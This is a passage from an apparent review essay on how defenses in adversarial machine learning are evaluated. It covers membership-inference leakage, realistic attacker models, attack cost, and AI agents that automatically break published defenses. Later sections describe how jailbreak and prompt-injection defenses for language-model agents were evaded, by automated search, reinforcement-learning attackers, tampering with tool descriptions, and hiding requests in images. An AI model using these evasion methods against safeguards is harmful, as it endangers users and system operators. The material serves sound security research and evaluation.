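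The impossibility proof matters more than the attack for anyone planning a successor, because it rules out some goals for any disguise of the kind it covers. An attack on one scheme doesn't settle whether a better disguise would work.

Data-free distillation is based on a similar intuition, since its final model is trained only on synthetic images. Some papers had argued that it was private because these images did not look like the originals. Of the five defenses, it leaked the least on random images but nearly the most on canaries, so how the images look to a person is a poor guide to what they reveal.

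### Later work

The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts the 2024 findings and recommends differential privacy tuned to strike a practical balance between privacy and accuracy. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tests three levels of differential privacy in a genomics challenge run by NIST and warns that non-adaptive tests may underestimate the worst leakage.

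*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that most membership inference attacks fail under realistic conditions, and that few attackers have the resources to train the 32 to 256 shadow models LiRA needs. The training time depends on the target model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them would take about 26 hours, but nobody could retrain a large language model that many times. Evaluators can still use smaller models to test a defense.

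The review also objects that tests usually assume half the candidates are members. When LiRA identifies 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 99% of its accusations are correct under that assumption, but only about 46% are correct if one candidate in a hundred is a member. However, the attacker can raise the threshold for making an accusation. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still identified 2.2% of members, and about 96% of its accusations would be correct even with one member in a hundred.

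*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) shows that the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss closely tracks LiRA's success. The ratio can warn of privacy risk with less computation than LiRA because it doesn't require running an attack. However, it can't identify the most exposed records because it compares only average losses.

Work on language models has found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for a language model. Its vocabulary can reveal what was in the text used to build it. Several defenses weakened a fixed attack, but an attacker who adapted could recover the signal. Removing rare tokens left an AUC of 0.761 at one setting. Stronger pruning lowered it to about 0.591, but only by deleting roughly 115,000 tokens. No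 defense lowered the AUC to 0.5, the value for guessing, while keeping a production-sized vocabulary. Since AUC is an average measure, these figures may understate the risk to the most exposed text.

The evidence is thinner for systems that look up documents before answering. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that filtering results or returning coarser scores can reduce leakage, but that attackers may recover the signal by rephrasing their queries. It calls the problem open.

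One recent defense has survived the adaptive attacks its own designers ran. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) protects a record with a "shield" of copies or near-duplicates. The designers adapted LiRA for an attacker who knows the shield images. On 24 vulnerable records, the attack identified at most 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, no better than chance. The designers also proved a limit on attacks whose queries are nearly independent of the record, but don't claim that the defense is immune to all future attacks.

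Near-duplicates made records easier to identify under SELENA, but here they hide whether the exact record was in the training data. That may not be what a person wants kept private. If the data contains eight near-copies of someone's medical scan, hiding whether it also contains the original does little for that person's privacy.

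## Is worst-case testing too strict for deployed systems?

Critics say that few people who attack real systems behave like the attacker in an adaptive evaluation. They argue that real attackers rarely know the defense, rarely make the effort to design an attack against it, and don't restrict themselves to small changes. The first two differences would make the usual test too hard, but the third would make it too easy, because the test excludes the large changes that real attackers make.

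### Attackers who make large changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice. They found no compelling example. A subtle change often helps an attacker, but someone who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one. Real attackers have other limits:

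| Attacker | What the altered input must still do | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone streaming a boxing match illegally | Be watchable | The cropping and background, or they can film a television screen |
| Spammer | Deliver an advertisement | Everything else, including drawing a new image from scratch |
| Malware author | Run and do its damage | Almost any of the code |
| Banned visitor facing cameras and guards | Look like an ordinary person | Their disguise |
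| Thief unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition | Nothing | Anything |

Papers on defenses often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any lighting conditions. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that anyone has much financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

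Gilmer and colleagues then tested the MNIST network from Mądry's team, which had resisted every attack within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, leaving the digit readable. This attack used no information about the network, and half the time it caused an error within six tries. Another attack, which changed only the background, reduced accuracy to 0%.

A defense can help the simplest attacker, who submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. If the defense lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 87%, this attacker needs about 8 tries on average instead of 20. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that people should assume a loss of clean accuracy makes a system less secure.

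Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate passage. He thinks it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them. FGSM images are a tiny share of all possible images, but most undefended models misclassify them, so an attacker can rely on them. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

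That threshold came from a ten-step attack. If a stronger attack lowered the defended model's accuracy further, attackers would have to be present more often for the defense to be worthwhile. Anyone weighing a defense against its drawbacks therefore still needs a strong attack to measure its benefit.

Norm limits match real threats poorly, but Carlini and colleagues defend them by arguing that a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This follows if the realistic attacker can also make the small changes, as someone uploading an image can, but it may not follow if the attacker can't set each input value separately. In network intrusion detection, for example, a model judges traffic by measurements that depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one of them.

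The complaint about small changes applies to the usual threat model, and designers can address it and still use adaptive attacks. They could allow lines, cropping and new backgrounds, then search for the most damaging combination. Gilmer and colleagues suggest the easier test of keeping some kinds of change out of training and measuring accuracy on those. They prefer it partly because later work had so often disproved claims of worst-case robustness. But they concede that random changes usually do less damage than changes an attacker chooses, so a good score would not show that a model can resist an intelligent attacker.

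### Attackers who know little

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the complaint about attackers' knowledge to intrusion detection. Real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, and its owners don't intend outsiders to query it, so the paper argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need neither gradients nor queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view, especially of models that keep changing after deployment. For phishing, in which fake websites trick people into giving up passwords, *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) argues that the likely attacker has partial knowledge of the detector.

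Carlini and colleagues answer that a defender can't count on keeping a design secret, and they see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Some defenders can't keep even the model secret. Google Chrome's phishing detector runs inside the browser, so anyone can install a copy and study it. According to *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), researchers had shown that attackers could evade the detector before Google added an image classifier to it. Attackers can learn much less about a filter that runs on a company's own servers, so the assumption of full access suits that kind of system less well.

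A defense that fails against a fully informed attacker might still stop one who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* tested this with nine defenses. The attacker had the training images but not the defended model, and attacked through a substitute network trained on the labels that the defense returned. The paper calls this attack adaptive because it uses these labels, but the attacker uses no knowledge of how the defense works, so it is a weaker test than the adaptive attacks of Tramèr and colleagues.

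Four of the nine defenses also appear in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, so their results under both kinds of attack are available. The last column compares each defense with an undefended network on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | White-box adaptive attack | Black-box attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | Caught 0% of adversarial images | Up to 31.9 points better than no defense |
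| Ensemble Diversity | 0% accuracy | Slightly worse than no defense |
| Error Correcting Codes | Below 5% accuracy | Worse, unless the attacker had only 1% of the training images |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 0% accuracy | About the same or slightly worse |

Three of these four defenses didn't help against the weaker attacker either, so the strict test was not misleading for them. Ensemble Diversity is the most surprising failure, because its networks learn to make different mistakes, which one might expect to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

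The Odds are Odd supports the critics, since it helped against this attacker despite being useless against a fully informed one. The benefit varied by dataset, however. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, it was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

The best result came from Buffer Zones, a defense designed for this kind of attacker. It runs several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation of the image, and rejects the image unless they all agree. Rejection also leaves the attacker with fewer labels for training the substitute. The strongest version improved accuracy under attack by up to 66.7 points on CIFAR-10, but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

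There are two reasons for caution about this result. The transformations are fixed, so if they leaked, the defender would have to choose new ones and retrain the classifiers. The study also left out query-only attacks, on the grounds that even a little randomness weakens them. But Buffer Zones is not randomized, so a decision-based attack might do better.

Other defenses try to stop query-based attacks by remembering past queries and rejecting new ones that are too similar. Two of these, Blacklight and PIHA, did very well against the best attacks of their time, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) disputes that such defenses are safe. The attacks may also be weaker than they look. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but it found the attacks less effective on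 real cloud services and attributes this to common mistakes in how researchers had tested them. Poor tests can therefore exaggerate the danger from a limited attacker as well as the strength of a defense.

### Attackers who take the easy way

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams therefore give adversarial defenses a low priority. The group included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

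Apruzzese and colleagues also studied pages that a security company's deep-learning phishing detector had flagged as uncertain. The detector flagged about 9,000 in July 2022 alone, and human experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found low-effort tricks known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confidently accept a page, that page would not have been among the uncertain ones. The incident database has a similar gap, because people can't report evasions they don't notice. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients even if nobody can prove it.

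More recent papers add little direct observation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* also says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

Surveys of people who build or protect deployed systems have mixed results. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". But interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) revealed semi-automated fraud against real systems.

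The surveys are better evidence of practitioners' worries than of attackers' behavior. Most people interviewed in 2021 did not adequately understand how to secure their systems. Many security analysts surveyed in 2020 assumed that common machine-learning software already resisted adversarial attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier work to argue that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realize.

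Attackers can also adapt without computing gradients. A phisher who learns that a detector compares logos can design an attack against it by redrawing the logo until the page gets through. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* describes phishers as adapting continuously, often with very simple changes.

Gradients mainly save the evaluator time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack that picks promising changes with gradients and then tries many of them. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow a similar strategy, choosing changes at random and keeping the best. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper does not report observing such an attacker.

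A real attacker usually has to get past other defenses as well as the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers stop attacks that need many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not know which message caused a rejection.

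*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends treating a system's security and its model's robustness as separate questions. For instance, a voice assistant could notify its owner of every command it receives, which would help against hidden commands even if the speech model stayed vulnerable. A company that relies on such measures still has to test them against an attacker who knows about them.

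What attackers usually do matters less when a worst-case test is meant to find rare failures or to compare machines with people, which is another use that Carlini and colleagues give. But a model that fails such a test may still be reliable in ordinary use, because the input that the search found might almost never occur by chance.

### When more attackers adapt

Suppose attackers succeed 90% of the time against an undefended system. A defense cuts this to 10% for attackers who do not adapt, but only to 85% for those who do. If a share a of attackers adapts and everyone makes the same number of attempts, the overall success rate is

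$$10\%\,(1-a) + 85\%\,a = 10\% + 75\%\,a$$

| Share of attackers who adapt | Success rate with the defense | Reduction from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.75% | 76.25 points |
| 60% | 55% | 35 points |
| 100% | 85% | 5 points |

When 5% adapt, the defense prevents most successful attacks, and rejecting it because of the 85% figure would be a mistake. Even at 60%, it may be worth having if it costs little. Worst-case testing gives only the last row, which is the right one for judging a claim of white-box robustness but a poor guide to what the company would gain this year.

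The share of attackers who adapt can change once the defense is in use. Suppose adapting takes 30 hours of work worth $3,000, and each successful attack earns $20. If adapting raises the chance of success by 75 percentage points, it adds an average of $15 per attempt, so the work pays for itself after 200 attempts. A spammer who sends thousands of messages would adapt, while someone who attacks once wouldn't. If the spammer then sells the method for $150, other attackers recover the price after ten attempts.

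Attackers who adapt may also make the most attempts. If 5% of attackers adapt and each makes 20 times as many attempts as each of the others, they account for 51% of all attempts, and the overall success rate is about 48% rather than the 13.75% in the table. An estimate based only on the share of attackers who adapt can therefore badly understate the damage.

A defense that works only until attackers respond can still be useful if the defender can respond too. Gilmer and colleagues praise an email filter designed to catch spammers who misspelled suspicious words, because real spammers were doing this at the time. They call such defenses reactive, and suggest that some of the detectors that adaptive attacks defeated might have been useful in this way. Designers who want to make that case should state which existing attack their defense targets and how quickly they could update it.

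### Reporting what an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a middle position. They see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, and they want researchers to report the resources an attack requires. For the invented defense above, a useful report would include the 10% and 85% success rates and the 30 hours an attacker needs to get from one to the other. A company could then weigh those 30 hours against what its own attackers stand to gain.

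Few papers provide such figures. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none of the 88 measured human effort. Papers on attacks usually counted queries instead.

The number of queries an attack uses can be a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, but among the leading teams, the third-place team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of attack algorithms. Suya, Suri and colleagues also want evaluators to count the time an attack takes on the attacker's own computer (*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating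 Black-Box Attacks*, 2024).

Queries, hours and money are useful measures of an attack's difficulty in different situations. A query limit matters for a service that can block suspicious accounts, but not for a detector that attackers can run on their own computers. Hours depend on skill, so evaluators should report who did the work. Money makes attacks easier to compare, but wages differ and prices change, especially if AI agents make attacks cheaper. Evaluators should also separate the cost of developing an attack from the cost of reusing it. In the example, the $3,000 is a large expense for one message but comes to three cents per message for 100,000.

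Evaluators who report how much effort it takes to break a defense still need a strong adaptive attack. The effort they measure is only an upper bound on what the easiest successful attack requires, because someone else may find an easier way. Carlini, for example, broke the honeypot defense in only two and a half hours after its designers' own adaptive attacks had done poorly.

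## Can adaptive attacks be automated?

If a program could design adaptive attacks, the field would no longer depend on a few experts to check its defenses. Tramèr and colleagues write that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. As evidence, they point to AutoAttack, which was run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied. AutoAttack only partly broke two defenses that they broke completely.

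Four defenses are a small sample, but AutoAttack later did badly on the multi-resolution defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan too. A fixed set of attacks is not enough, but a program might still be able to do what an expert does, which is to read a new defense, guess why it might fail and write an attack for it. AI agents, language models that can run code and act on the results, now attempt this.

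### Agents against image classifiers

In 2023 Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a published defense, with help from GPT-4. Carlini is an expert and directed the work throughout, so the case shows that a language model can assist with an attack but not that it can produce one alone.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents working alone. Each agent gets a defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return altered images within the budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

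They searched about 600,000 papers for defenses and picked out 211 varied ones with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course, each a published defense rewritten to be as easy to analyze as possible.

The preprint came out in March 2025. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version for that year's ICML.

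| Agent | Real defenses broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

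The agents in the preprint worked in four steps, so it is possible to see where they got stuck. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 real implementations:

| Step | Defenses that got this far | Usual reason for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 | The defense altered images with code that was hard to convert |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | A component had no simple differentiable substitute |
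| Succeed with FGSM | 13 | The gradient pointed in a useless direction |
| Succeed with PGD | 11 | The agent found no way around a masked gradient |

Half of the 40 failures were programming problems at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. The other half mostly involved gradients, the part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues say needs a person. Agents often failed at this part but sometimes succeeded.

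Even a perfect agent might score less than 100%, because some of the defenses may be robust. For example, the adversarially trained network from Mądry's team keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under the strongest known attack, so it would count as unbroken.

Published papers also describe successful attacks on some of the defenses, and the models may have seen these papers in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

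An agent that usually fails can still be useful, because its successes are easy to check. The attempts in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a conference could afford to run an agent on every submission whose code works. However, a failed attack would be only weak evidence that a defense is robust. If 5% of defenses are robust and an agent breaks only 37% of the weak ones, a defense that survives its attack has about an 8% chance of being robust.

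Nobody seems to have published results on this benchmark with models from 2026. The public record of attempts, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores in the table probably understate what current agents can do, because many of the failures were programming problems and agents have since become much better at programming.

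The closest newer evidence is about attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents could improve an attack gradually because every attempt got a score. The paper calls this a step towards fully automated adaptive testing, but finding a better general-purpose attack is different from explaining why a particular defense fails.

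### Defenses for language models

An attacker can target a language model in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its designers have forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers were testing defenses against these attacks less well than they had tested image defenses a decade earlier. Most evaluators reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general algorithm with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

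Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. The program proposes some text, scores the model's response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to propose better ones. One version follows gradients. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and a third has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past defenses by hand.

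| Defense | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of attack | Search | 96% |
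| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate detector | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from following a secret instruction | Reinforcement learning | Evaded in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

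The tests used different tasks and models, so the table can't rank the defenses.

The most direct evidence about automation comes from the attack on MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense. When it also had the details of MELON's design and code, the language model inside the search quickly found a way to make the attack behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. A program adapted an attack to a defense, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this cannot be automated.

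People still did much of the work. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defense and decided what feedback the program would get. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the language models that evaluators use as judges can be fooled too. Attacks on image classifiers don't need such a judge, because a program can compare the classifier's answer with the correct label.

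The search attack succeeded on 69% of a selected set of cases, while the people in the contest collectively succeeded on all of them. Against image classifiers, however, simple algorithms find adversarial examples far better than people do. Gradients work well on images because pixel values can change gradually, but text consists of separate words, and a small change in wording can alter a model's response unpredictably.

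However, the comparison favors the contestants, because a case counted as a success if any of several hundred people solved it. It shows that people could find attacks that the search missed, but not that a typical person would do better than the search.

### Tests of AI agents in 2026

Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model can send emails or make payments. Researchers have tested many defenses for such agents in 2026, with very different results.

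Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked agents that browse websites. A language model revised the wording and appearance of a pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defense. The attacker knew how each defense worked but did not have its weights. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against 10 defense setups for one type of agent and 11 for another.

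Other automated attacks have achieved much less. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its attack raised the success rate against PIGuard from 6.6% to 14.8% with one underlying model. That is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached, although the tasks and models differed. *APEX* (2026), which presents a new defense, left AutoDojo out of its adaptive tests because it had done little better than the original fixed attacks.

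Attacks designed by hand can also be weak. In *AgentDyn* (2026), one raised the attack success rate from 0.9% to 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.0% to 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The paper concludes that attacks on the newest models lag behind the defenses. If so, low success rates are weaker evidence of security than they appear.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, designed an attack that did worse than a fixed one. They tested Progent, which checks every action an agent proposes against a list of permissions. A language model writes and updates that list, and the attack was meant to make the model approve a harmful action.

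The fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 4.2% against Progent. The tailored attack did worse against Progent, at 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to look harmless to the permission writer also made the agent less likely to obey.

The 2.6% understates Progent's failure rate, because an attacker who knows about the defense can still use the fixed attack. Taking the more successful attack in each of the three applications tested gives an average of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues also never ran the tailored attack on an undefended agent, so they can't tell whether Progent stopped it or it would have failed anyway. They acknowledge that the attack may have been weak, and they tested only one small language model.

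*AutoDojo* also found Progent hard to attack. But an agent that completes few requests of any kind is hard to misuse, and on the same tasks, agents protected by Progent completed fewer than 7% of ordinary requests, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% for the two undefended agents.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense, built at the AI company Perplexity, that tracks an agent's actions and steps in when they break the user's instructions or go well beyond what similar tasks normally require. The researchers developed three attacks against it and also tried them on an undefended agent, a comparison missing from the Progent test. The table gives the success rates. PAIR and the search are automated.

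| Attack | No defense | RATION | RATION with an added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Tailored by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The hand-tailored attack again did worse than the fixed one, because it seldom worked even without a defense (first column). Its 0.6% success rate against RATION is therefore poor evidence that the defense is strong. The search attack is more informative. It did no better than the fixed attack on the undefended agent but succeeded more than twice as often against RATION, so its advantage came from adapting to the defense.

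The successful automated attacks mostly worked by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION's threat model assumes an attacker can't touch, so they don't refute RATION's claim. When Du and colleagues added a check that restores the original descriptions, the attacks' success rate fell to 1.2%. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the attacks searched again for weaknesses in the patched version or only reused their old text.

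Automation also makes it easy to repeat an attack, so the success rate of an automated attack means little without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in which an adaptive attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives newer figures, in which attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, while attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within fifteen.

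### Errors that a better attack would not reveal

Some evaluations go wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, separate filters that block harmful requests before they reach a language model. The model may refuse a request that the guardrail lets through, but evaluators usually credit all refusals to the guardrail.

Zhang and colleagues counted the two kinds separately for one text-only guardrail in front of two models. The guardrail's share of the refusals depended on what it was given to read:

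| What the guardrail reads | Its share of the refusals |
|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 99% |

The last case can't happen in a deployed system, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. But benchmark files may store both versions, and evaluation code can pass the wrong one to the defense. In these tests, that mistake lowered the attack success rate to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. Another defense's apparent benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 when the defense read only what the attacker had sent.

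Zhang and colleagues say that exposing this failure "needs no stronger attack". A stronger attack might not expose it, because a guardrail that sees the plain request can block that request no matter how well the attacker disguises it. An automated attacker running inside the same faulty code would face the same problem, and its failure would look like evidence that the defense is robust.

The argument does not apply to the first row. An adaptive attacker could try moving a request into an image, and this would get past this guardrail. There is also no evidence yet that the mistake is common. Zhang and colleagues examined four other sets of evaluation code and a benchmark. They found designs that make the mistake easy to commit, but no published result that was inflated by it. Evaluators can avoid the mistake by testing the finished system from outside, where the defense receives only what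 the attacker sends.
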